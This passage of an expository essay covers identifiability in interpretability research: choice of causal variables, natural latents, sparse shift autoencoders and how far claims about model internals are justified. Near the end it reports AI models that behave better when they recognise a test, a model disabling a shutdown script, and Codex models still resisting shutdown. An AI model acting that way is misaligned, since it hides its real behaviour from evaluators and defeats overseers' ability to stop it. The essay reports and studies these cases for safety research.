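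Perhaps physics determines which interventions are simple. In Spirtes's example, changing C while leaving D alone requires moving both particles at the same moment by matching amounts. No mechanism could do this reliably, because the particles are in different places and it would have to send a signal between them faster than light. The positions therefore seem to be the right variables.

Spirtes accepts that this may work for the particles, but gives two reasons why it doesn't help with most causal research. First, we can predict the effects of an intervention even if no one produces it deliberately or reliably. People who pass a law or prescribe a drug usually don't know in advance which variable they are changing, and a drug might easily change total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two kinds. Second, the variables in psychology, biology and social science usually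 don't occupy separate places. Inflation and gross domestic product are properties of the same economy, just as mood and topic belong to the same customer writing the same review.

The second reason seems to me more important for interpretability, since most of the concepts people hope to find in language models are of this kind. However, neither reason shows that every description is equally useful to a given person. A shop that can send vouchers but has no staff to phone customers has a good reason to prefer s. Dong concludes that variable choice is "a highly pragmatic issue" that depends on a study's aim and context. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because once a doctor has decided to study heart disease, facts about the body determine whether total cholesterol is a suitable cause. But the resulting variables are right for certain questions and interventions, which is less than the phrase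 "the true variables" suggests.

### Choosing the simplest description

A researcher might instead prefer whichever variables give the simplest causal account. Spirtes shows that a bad choice of variables can make a simple system much more complicated. Suppose A causes B, with B := 3A plus noise, and the researcher describes them with 2A + B and A + 2B. Once the system has settled, each new variable depends on the other, so the single arrow from A to B has become a feedback loop. The noise terms also become correlated. When Spirtes wrote, no known algorithm could reliably recover a system with both feedback and correlated noise, even from unlimited data.

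But simplicity can also favour the unfamiliar variables. The description with t and r has no arrows, so it is simpler than the one with t and s. Similarly, replacing every variable in a linear system without feedback loops with its own noise term removes all the arrows. Always choosing the description with the fewest arrows would therefore remove every causal relation from such systems.

The rule works better if the researcher may redescribe only the latent variables and must leave the measured quantities as they are. Suppose mood affects both the harshness of a review and the number of exclamation marks. The description with t and s has three arrows, one from topic to mood and one from mood to each measurement. The description with t and r has four, because both variables affect both measurements. If mood affected only one measurement, each description would need two arrows. Each additional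 measurement that mood affects adds one arrow to the first description and two to the second.

So simplicity can give a reason to prefer s, but that reason depends on how the customers behave. If harshness and punctuation depended on how unhappy people were compared with others writing about the same topic, the count would favour r. The argument still requires deciding which quantities to keep fixed and believing that the simplest description is the right one. Eberhardt also considers how far simplicity and the possibility of intervening can help select among sets of variables.

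### Keeping what all the descriptions share

Another response is to accept the objection and change what recovery means, as Joshi and colleagues do in their position paper. They call the usual view Platonic because it assumes that the world has one privileged description that a representation should match. Their alternative is structuralism, the view that science gives us knowledge of relations but not of the things related. They cite the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who argued that the entities in scientific theories may change after a revolution while certain relations between them survive.

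On this reading, latent variables are coordinates. One can describe the same geometry with Cartesian or polar coordinates, and nobody asks which are the true ones. An identifiability theorem likewise specifies what stays the same in every description that the evidence allows, not which hidden entities exist. In the shop example, both descriptions predict that the phone calls leave customers in exactly the mood usual for their topic, but they don't both imply that the system contains one arrow.

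The conclusions that evidence can support depend on what people can do to the system. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. They call the possible interactions affordances, a term from the psychology of perception for what an environment lets someone do. A representation is then good enough if it preserves every distinction that the available interactions can reveal, even if it doesn't contain a unique set of true variables.

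The structuralist reading is a reasonable answer to the philosophical objection, and it explains why vouchers and phone calls lead to different variables. It replaces the question of which variables are real with the question of which interactions matter, which is easier to investigate but still needs an answer. Two teams with different tools may correctly recover different variables from the same system, so neither can call its variables the true ones without saying which interactions it used. The result also depends on which redescriptions count as harmless. If any invertible change does, s and r are interchangeable and the label "mood" has no special standing. If only reordering and rescaling do, s and r are different answers, but that stricter rule has to be justified.

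### Natural latents

If people can describe the same world in different ways, which variables will appear in every reasonable description? *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies this question with two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same system. Their models make the same predictions about two observable parts of the system, X₁ and X₂, but may use entirely different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, without knowing which one Bob uses.

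Their answer relies on two conditions. A latent variable satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known, so it accounts for everything that connects them. It satisfies redundancy if its value can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. After the gas has settled, measuring either of two small regions that are not too close together gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Temperature is also a mediator, because once it is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about the motion in the other.

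The main theorem states that any mediator determines anything that is redundant. Let M be a mediator and let R be redundant, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. When both conditions hold exactly, there is a short proof:

1. Fix the value of M. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. A quantity that still varied could not be independent of an exact copy of itself.
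3. So R cannot vary once M is fixed, which means that M determines R.

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is also a mediator, so it determines every other redundant variable. It therefore contains the least information that any mediator can have, and two natural latents for the same X₁ and X₂ must determine each other.

So if Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's is a mediator, Bob's is guaranteed to determine hers. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latent variables provide this guarantee. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. He may also use X₂, for the same reason. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each be enough to determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

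### Approximate cases

Real examples rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem also includes an error bound. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the experiment. The coin's bias is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Once the bias is known, the two sets of flips are independent, so the bias is an exact mediator. The winning side is nearly redundant, because both sets usually have the same winner. They are likely to disagree only if the coin is almost fair. On average, someone who has seen the second set has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem's error bound is the mediation error, which is zero here, plus twice the redundancy error, so the bias determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits.

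The winning side is not a natural latent, because it does not account for everything the two sets share. If heads won the first set with 900 flips, it will probably win the second by a similar margin, but the winning side alone is not enough to predict that margin. The bias comes closer to meeting both conditions, since 1,000 flips are enough to estimate it to within about 0.03.

The quality of the approximation depends on how one divides the observations. For 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell expect much better error bounds from treating the first 500 rolls and the second 500 as two observations than from treating each roll as its own observation, because 500 rolls are enough to estimate the bias well, while a single roll reveals almost nothing about it.

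### When natural latents do not exist

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the same fact and are independent given that fact. Many related quantities don't meet this condition. For example, Spirtes's variables C and D have a correlation of 0.8, but any value of C can occur with any value of D. A function of C can therefore always equal a function of D only if both are constant, and a constant can't explain the correlation. Any variable that explains it must contain something that at least one of C and D does not determine.

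Even where natural latents exist, they do not settle the choice between s and r. Suppose a long review has two halves, each of which fully reveals both mood and topic, and the halves have nothing else in common. Then (t, s) is a natural latent, and so are (t, r) and every other invertible function of (t, s), because invertible functions preserve both mediation and redundancy. The theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob share the information, but they may divide it into different variables. This grade of recovery is called block identifiability.

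To single out mood, the shop needs two observations that share only mood, such as the review text and the satisfaction mark in the multiview example. Then s is a natural latent and r is not, because determining r requires knowing the topic, which the mark alone does not reveal. As with the vouchers, the preference for s comes from someone's choice of what evidence to use.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the agents. They must divide the observations into the same two parts and make the same predictions about those parts, although they may disagree about everything else. Each agent's latent variables must also explain the whole connection between the two parts. The refund network fails this last condition if it keeps only u = s + t, because it has then discarded information that both halves of the review contain, so u is not a mediator. In that case, the theorem gives no reason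 to expect mood to be a function of anything the network stores.

If all the assumptions hold, a translation from Bob's variables to Alice's exists, but it may be hard to find or compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people and machines would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They also suggest that systems with limited capacity will often come to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that preserves everything one part reveals about the other. This is plausible for a system that has to predict one part of its surroundings from another, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

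## What an identifiability result allows an interpreter to claim

If an interpreter says that one direction in a language model's activations "represents mood", some readers will conclude that a classifier can predict mood from that direction. Others will conclude that changing the direction changes what the model does, or that mood is encoded only there. In their position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask interpreters to state three things to prevent this confusion.

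An identifiability result concerns a particular quantity, such as the change in the probability of a refund when the strength of an activation direction rises by 1. It also depends on which interventions the researcher can make, such as adding multiples of that direction at one layer while the rest of the network runs as usual. The equivalence class contains every explanation that would have produced the same results.

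The interpreter may say only what is true of every explanation in the equivalence class. If the evidence allows a coordinate to be either s or −2s, the interpreter may say that it tracks mood, but not that higher values mean unhappier customers. If the evidence also allows s + t, the interpreter may not say that the coordinate tracks mood alone. This rule fits the structuralist reading of identifiability, since it keeps only what all the descriptions in the class share.

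### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions, which concern association, intervention and counterfactuals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues illustrate these levels with a language model that refuses some harmful requests. Let h be the activations at one layer, and let y record whether the model refuses.

At the level of association, a researcher only observes. If refusals y are more common for some activations h than for others, then p(y | h) differs from p(y). This supports the claim that a classifier can decode refusal from the layer, but it doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might detect that a prompt mentions weapons and affect both h and y by separate routes.

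At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces h with another value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" means that the researcher set the value. If the model refuses more often, intervening at this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts. But other parts of the network might have the same effect, so this is not evidence of *the* refusal mechanism. It also does not show that the intervention would work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

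A counterfactual question concerns one case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular successful jailbreak if h had been h̃. Average effects don't answer this. Suppose the model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts normally and 70 after the intervention. Thirty prompts could have switched from an answer to a refusal, or 50 could have switched to a refusal while 20 switched from a refusal to an answer. Even a correct answer to the counterfactual question for one prompt may not apply to other prompts.

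Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps: infer the unobserved circumstances of the case, change the variable, and work out what follows with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that swapping activations performs only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability rest on interventional evidence. This seems too strict for some questions. The researcher knows all the network's weights, so once the prompt and any random sampling are fixed, there are no unobserved circumstances to infer. Rerunning the jailbreak with h̃ then shows what would have happened.

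The difficulty arises again with questions about concepts. For example, to find out whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, a researcher must know which activations to change and which to leave alone. The paper does not settle when activation swapping and counterfactual reasoning agree.

Evidence at the right level can still fit several explanations. All 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network passed the same test, so passing it could not show that a circuit was the only one.

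### Do papers claim more than their evidence supports?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read each paper and rated every claim on the level of evidence its method can provide and the level its wording implies. Probing counts as association, and activation swapping counts as intervention. Wording such as "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" implies the highest level.

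Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) were worded above the level of their evidence, 76 by one level and 23 by two. Overclaiming was as common in the body of a paper as in the abstract. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%.

Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 itself with a fixed prompt, then repeated the ratings. Agreement was measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Ratings of the methods met the preset threshold of 0.6, with an alpha of 0.66, but ratings of the wording missed it at 0.56. All seven models gave the same wording rating to only 34% of claims. The share of claims rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% across models. For Opus 4.5 it was 42%, compared with 53.5% in its original, more interactive session.

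The problem is partly that the words have no settled meaning. The study's instructions classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the paper's checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" under association. The instructions also made no allowance for hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Reclassifying 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrasing lowered the overall rate to 47%.

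The study is decent evidence that readers could often take claims in interpretability papers too strongly, but the exact figure depends heavily on who does the rating. The study doesn't show that the papers' findings are wrong, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn against using it that way.

### Matching the guarantee to the use

Some uses of a representation don't require full recovery. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose a minimum guarantee for each of three tasks, and the table adds examples from the shop.

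| Use | Minimum guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classification | linear | predict refunds from mood and topic |
| Steering | block | make reviews unhappier without changing their topic |
| Editing one fact | element-wise | change how much a review discusses price, and nothing else |

These are proposals, and the paper lists the weakest guarantee that suffices for steering or editing in practice as an open question.

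To see how a claim can hold under one guarantee and fail under a weaker one, suppose a network stores

c₁ = s + t

c₂ = s − t

The stored variables are linear mixtures of mood and topic, and they are good enough for classification because any linear rule for the true variables has an equivalent linear rule for the stored ones. For example, the refund rule s + t > 1.5 becomes c₁ > 1.5, and a classifier for mood can use s = (c₁ + c₂)/2.

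Now an interpreter steers by adding 1 to c₁ while leaving c₂ alone. This raises both s and t by 0.5, so the reviews become unhappier and also shift towards the product. The claim "this coordinate changes one concept" would be true under element-wise identifiability, but it is false here. The right steering direction is to add 1 to both coordinates, which raises s by 1 and leaves t unchanged. Finding that direction requires further evidence, such as labelled reviews or pairs that differ only in mood.

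Block identifiability lies between these cases. With the coordinates 3s, t + p and t − p, the interpreter can change mood without changing the topic. But adding 1 to t + p raises both t and p by 0.5. This is acceptable for steering towards product and price together, but useless for editing price alone.

The paper describes element-wise identifiability as the strongest guarantee, one that includes the others. This is true when only the order and scale of the variables remain unknown. Looser theorems allow any invertible function of each variable, so a network can store s³ and t. This keeps s and t separate, but a linear classifier cannot reproduce the refund rule from those values.

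### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) aims for element-wise identifiability in language models. Its autoencoders train on the differences between pairs of texts, while ordinary sparse autoencoders train on single texts.

They assume that a text's activation is z = Ac, where c lists the strengths of all its concepts and A is an unknown matrix. There are probably far more concepts than dimensions, so nobody can invert A. But if two texts share most of their concepts, the shared ones cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other:

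z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c)

If only mood and topic ever differ within a pair, the differences involve just two columns of A. The method therefore avoids the problem of superposition, provided that the number of concepts that ever change is no greater than the number of dimensions in the layer.

A linear encoder turns each difference into a list of numbers, and a linear decoder rebuilds the difference from the list. Training requires no labels for which concepts changed. It minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of non-zero entries in the list. In practice, it limits the entries' average absolute size instead, which is easier to optimise.

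Suppose the shop has equal numbers of pairs that differ in mood only, in topic only, and in both. Describing the change with s and t takes one non-zero number when only mood or only topic differs, and two when both differ. Describing it with the blends a and b always takes two. The limit on non-zero entries therefore favours the true variables, s and t.

The theorem guarantees recovery of the changing concepts up to order and scale, and each column of the decoder is then a steering vector for one concept. Besides the linear model, it requires the following:

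- The changing concepts have linearly independent directions in the activations, and their changes together span every combination of these concepts.
- For any two changing concepts, some pairs of texts change one but not the other, and vice versa.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.
- The limit on non-zero entries equals the true average number of changed concepts.

The concepts may be correlated, and a pair may even change all of them but one.

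The guarantee fails if mood and topic always change together. If the sizes of the two changes vary independently, describing the difference within each pair takes two numbers, whether we use s and t or a and b. Sparsity then gives no reason to prefer either, and only linear identifiability remains. If the two always change in the same proportion, linear identifiability is lost too, because every difference lies along a single direction.

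A coordinate can measure a variable correctly and still be unsafe to steer with. If topic (t) sometimes changes alone but mood (s) never does, the coordinates s and s + t are exactly as sparse as s and t. An interpreter who used the first coordinate to measure mood would get the right answer, but raising it while holding s + t fixed would lower t by the same amount.

The requirement of continuous variation also matters. If every change has size exactly 1, t − s does not change when mood and topic both change. For pairs where only mood changes, only topic changes, or both change, the changes in s and t − s have 2, 1 and 1 non-zero entries, while the changes in s and t have 1, 1 and 2. The totals are equal, so sparsity again cannot be used to choose between the two coordinate systems.

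### Tests of the method

The method reached an MCC of at least 0.993 on synthetic data with 3 to 10 concepts, where the assumptions held. A simpler affine baseline scored between 0.77 and 0.87.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues then used activations from the final layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Some data sets consisted of word pairs that differ in language, gender or both. Others came from existing collections of prompts about behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The table compares the resulting MCCs with those of ordinary SAEs that other groups had trained on much larger data sets.

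| What differs within pairs | Gemma: sparse shift | Gemma: ordinary SAE | Pythia: sparse shift | Pythia: ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Language, gender or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language, with French and German correlated | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

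The clearest success is on Gemma in the correlated case, where the theory predicts an advantage. On Pythia, the advantage over the ordinary SAE almost disappeared, although the method still clearly beat the SAEs that the researchers trained themselves. The results for behaviours are weaker. A linear probe with access to the labels scored 1.00 for sycophancy on Gemma and 0.98 on Pythia, so the information was present, but the unsupervised method did not isolate it.

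The recovered directions were also useful for steering. A direction for turning English into French, learned from words for occupations, worked better on words for household objects than the directions from ordinary SAEs did. Identifiability should make this kind of transfer possible, though moving from one list of words to another is a modest change of domain.

These experiments only partly test the theorem because they depart from its assumptions. The theorem requires continuous variation, but the word pairs are binary contrasts, such as English versus French. It also requires one coordinate per changing concept, but the language-model experiments used as many coordinates as the activation has dimensions. In a separate check, using extra coordinates lowered the MCC from 0.93–0.99 to 0.69–0.76, yet steering became more accurate. Good steering must therefore depend partly on something other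 than element-wise recovery, at least as the MCC measures it. The MCC is also imperfect, since Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found that every identifiability metric fails in at least one common evaluation setting.

Suitable pairs may be hard to obtain. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest drawing any two texts at random from a data set, but their main tests used pairs designed to contrast particular concepts. Two random sentences from an encyclopedia may differ in almost everything. Across a large collection of such pairs, the number of concepts that change could exceed the number of dimensions in the layer, and the superposition problem that the method was meant to avoid would return.

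### Other methods with guarantees

The order of the words can also provide extra evidence. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) assume that each concept's strength at one token is a weighted sum of the strengths of concepts at earlier tokens and of other concepts at the same token, plus independent noise. They prove that the concepts can be recovered up to order and scale if the links between concepts are sparse enough and earlier concepts affect later ones in sufficiently varied ways. With a further condition, the links can be recovered too.

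On synthetic data with up to 1,024 dimensions, the method kept an MCC of about 0.9. An earlier nonlinear method with similar guarantees ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. This important practical gain depends on the linear model, which Song and colleagues defend partly by arguing that nonlinear methods cannot handle activations of this size.

They then trained the method on Pythia-160m's activations from 50 million tokens. In legal texts, it found a link from a feature for "appeals" to a later feature for "affirmed", as one would expect from reports of court decisions. It also linked nationalities to the nouns that tend to follow them. On a standard SAE benchmark, it performed about as well as ordinary SAEs.

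The links are plausible, but they don't test the theorem's assumptions. Counting words would also show that "affirmed" tends to follow "appeals" in court reports. The theorem requires a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere, which rules out concepts whose strength is exactly zero in most texts, as SAEs usually describe them. The algorithm assumes Laplace noise, whose density isn't smooth because it has a sharp corner at zero. Most of the reported examples use 3,072 features, while the setting that matches the theory has 768, the number of dimensions in the layer.

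The SAE theorem by Nelson and colleagues has an advantage here, because researchers can test its main consequence, agreement between runs, without knowing the true features. On Pythia-160M, the full version of their method fell short on this test, and it is unclear why. For all three methods, the evidence from real models consists mainly of good results that the theory would predict, with little direct testing of its assumptions.

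### Names, use and approximate assumptions

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't show which concept the recovered variable represents. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues looked for a gender direction by choosing the decoder column that correlated most strongly with gender labels in a set of biographies. Adding that column to Gemma's last layer produced many more female pronouns in texts about chief executives and physicists, but some of the published samples are odd. At the highest strength, one continuation switched to Japanese. In another sample, a chief executive "sheathed her knife" and became "he" in the next sentence. In a third, a male physicist worked late to "sheathe the sun in silence". The direction may partly promote words that begin with "she", regardless of their meaning.

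"Gender" and "words beginning with she" would correlate with the labels in much the same way. To choose between such names, an interpreter needs examples that fit one name but not the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make the same point about honesty and formality, which are impossible to tell apart if every honest example in the data is also formal.

Identification also doesn't prove that the network uses the variable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues say this explicitly about sparse shift autoencoders, whose guarantee covers the representation but not its role in the computation. As with probes, how easily a variable can be extracted may not match how much the network relies on it. An identified variable gives researchers a well-defined target for an intervention, but they still have to intervene to test whether the network uses it.

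Finally, these guarantees can be fragile when the assumptions hold only roughly. Suppose 98% of the shop's pairs change both mood and topic, 1% change mood alone and 1% change topic alone. This satisfies the requirement that each concept sometimes change without the other. The true variables need 1.98 non-zero numbers on average, and the blends a and b need 2. If the researcher sets the limit at 2 instead of 1.98, the blends meet it, and they reconstruct the data as well as the true variables do.

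Nobody knows the correct limit for a real language model. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues choose theirs by checking how well runs with different seeds agree. The theorem describes the exact optimum and doesn't bound the error for a slightly wrong limit or a model that is not quite linear. As with networks that make nearly identical predictions, a small departure from the ideal can allow a very different representation. Researchers could partly address this by reporting how often each concept changes without the others, and how much worse the best blended solution scores than the one they chose.

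## Whether interpretability needs the true variables

Some researchers think interpretability researchers can do their work without guarantees that depend on such delicate conditions, in which case the guarantees would matter less. They propose to judge methods by what people achieve with them.

### Judging methods by results

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now starts from a final goal, such as finding evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers. It then chooses a proxy task, which is an objective task on today's models where success would make the researchers more confident that they had moved closer to the goal. The team tries simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written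 reasoning.

Their main example is a 2025 safety evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had no proof that this direction was a true variable of the network, yet subtracting it partly repaired the evaluation. SAEs did no better than this simple steering vector, despite the effort the field had put into them.

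The best argument for this approach is that it shows researchers whether they are making progress. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In hindsight, the researchers could not say how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it. They learned more from predicting that classifiers built on SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, because that prediction could fail, and it mostly did. Progress is even harder to measure for researchers who aim to recover the true variables. Nobody has a list of the correct features of a language model, so they could refine a method for years without learning whether it was getting closer to those features.

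Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious research to stop, and they concede that undirected work may produce the most important discoveries. They also warn that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, could score perfectly on a benchmark but still miss real deception.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can reason more without writing it down, so their text may reveal less about what they are doing.

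This change shows what the team considers urgent, which is only indirect evidence about whether recovering true variables is worthwhile. The team also still has to answer causal questions, because part of its work is to find out why models misbehaved, for example when they attacked real computer systems. Lindsey notes that the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Finding a direction that merely correlates with the misbehaviour would not explain why it happened.

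### Known and unknown concepts

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two large studies from 2025 that compared SAEs with simpler methods. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks about text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on an SAE's features for the same activations. The classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform those trained on activations, even when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

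Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B in a benchmark called AxBench. Four other methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE. The researchers also tried to make the model include a given concept in its answers, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when a user asks what to visit. A language model rated each answer on whether it was fluent, relevant and included the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both beat steering with SAE features.

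Peng and colleagues don't find this surprising. An SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation, so a classifier that relies on it has less information. Prompting works well because developers train language models to follow instructions. But both studies start with a concept somebody has already named, and Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for.

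In one example, Movva and colleagues studied what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis that headlines with a certain property attract more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences or direct prompting did, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

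This procedure doesn't require true variables, because the researchers can check a hypothesis without the feature that suggested it. Suppose the shop's SAE has a feature for the blend u = s + t, and a language model wrongly describes it as "anger". The shop labels its reviews for anger and finds that angry customers do ask for more refunds. The hypothesis is still correct, though it leaves out the topic. Training with another seed might produce different hypotheses, but the shop can run several seeds and test all the resulting hypotheses.

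Hypotheses about the network itself need a different check. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active when the model finished the first line, so the researchers suspected that it had planned the rhyme. They tested this by intervening on the model, since labelling more poems could not have confirmed it, and the results supported the hypothesis.

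### Detecting a concept and controlling it

A feature may detect a concept without affecting how the model uses it. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions. An SAE found a feature that was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. They then gave the model unfinished sequences and held this feature at zero, its maximum or minus its maximum. In the examples they report, which needed 1, 2, 4 or 8 more expressions, the model still generated the right number every time. The feature would therefore be useful for monitoring when one expression remains, but not for steering how many the model generates.

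Mueller and colleagues found a subtler problem when they applied SAEs to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using their sentences with four known concepts. Each concept was spread over many features, and simple classifiers needed at least ten features before adding more brought diminishing returns. The SAEs still scored well on the usual measures: most features responded to only one concept, and the classifiers could recover all four concepts from the features.

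They then tried to steer each value of a concept, such as past tense or positive sentiment, by setting the feature with the largest estimated effect on that value to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the last layer measured how much every value changed. The selectivity score is the change in the intended value divided by the total change in the values of the other concepts.

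| Type of SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The table gives average selectivity for two levels of correlation between a pair of concepts in the SAE's training data. Steering usually had the intended effect, but it also changed many unrelated concepts. The scores look worse than they are because the divisor is the sum of the unintended changes. The four concepts have eleven values in total, and steering a sentiment should leave eight of them unchanged. At a selectivity of 0.3, each of the eight changes on average by about 40% as much as the intended one, which is still a lot of interference.

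Sparse shift autoencoders, which aim for element-wise identifiability, were clearly more selective in only one of the four settings. This may be because later layers connect concepts that an earlier layer stores separately. Both language models learned from ordinary text, where scientific sentences, for example, may tend to be more neutral in mood. If topic influences mood, changing the topic should change the mood, even with perfectly recovered variables. Selective steering therefore requires knowing both what the variables are and how they affect one another.

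The side effects were at least predictable. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the combined effect was almost the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. This suggests a way to cancel side effects without recovering the true variables. Suppose one feature raises mood by 1 and topic by 0.4, and another raises topic by 1 and mood by 0.2. Adding 1.09 units of the first and subtracting 0.43 units of the second raises mood by 1 and leaves topic unchanged. This works only if effects are proportional to steering strength, including at negative strengths, and the experiment does not establish that. It also corrects only measured side effects. The study covers only four concepts in artificially generated sentences, and it relies on probes rather than the text the steered models write.

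### When success carries over to new conditions

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider proxy tasks useful, but reply that researchers need causal reasoning to tell when success on a proxy will generalise. A good result usually has several possible explanations, and some imply that the method will fail elsewhere. Researchers are justified in relying on the method in new conditions only if the evidence rules out those explanations.

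In the evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, subtracting the direction may have removed only the model's awareness of being tested, in which case the 8% is some evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. But if the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it may itself have caused the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened but call it an important possibility to check. One could check by subtracting the same direction in situations the model already takes to be real. If misbehaviour rose there too, the direction must affect more than test awareness.

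A monitor can have the same problem. Suppose the shop uses the blend s + t to detect unhappy customers. In its existing reviews, mood and topic each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.9, so the blend correlates with mood at 0.97. If a redesigned website makes mood and topic independent, the blend's correlation with mood falls to 0.71. If unhappy customers start writing mainly about delivery, so that mood and topic correlate at −0.9, it falls to 0.22. A detector that uses s alone would be only slightly better on the old reviews, but it would keep working after either change.

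However, interpretation doesn't always require separate variables. If the shop wants to predict refund requests, the blend is exactly right in all three cases, because requests depend only on s + t. The shop needs a quantity whose relation to what it is predicting stays the same under the changes that actually occur, and that quantity may be a blend.

Separate variables become valuable when the relation itself changes. Suppose customers begin to ask for refunds whenever s exceeds 1, whatever they write about. Someone who has recovered s and t can learn the new rule from a few labelled reviews, but someone who has kept only u can't, because an unhappy review about delivery and a calm review about a product may have the same u. Recovering the true variables can therefore help with changes that nobody foresaw. But most of the theorems assume that the mixing function stays the same. If customers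 started using AI to write their reviews, mood and topic would shape the text differently, and an encoder that had correctly identified both might fail.

Some evidence suggests that an explanation of one model's behaviour can fail to carry over to other models. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and it always complied once the prompt stated that shutdown came first. Palisade later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. But researchers found this by testing more models, without having to recover any latent variables.

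The evidence that identification improves transfer is also limited, since the steering test of sparse shift autoencoders only covered transfer from one list of words to another. A better test would compare identified and unidentified features after a change large enough to break the correlations in the training data, with simple probes as a baseline.

### Interpretability for a particular user

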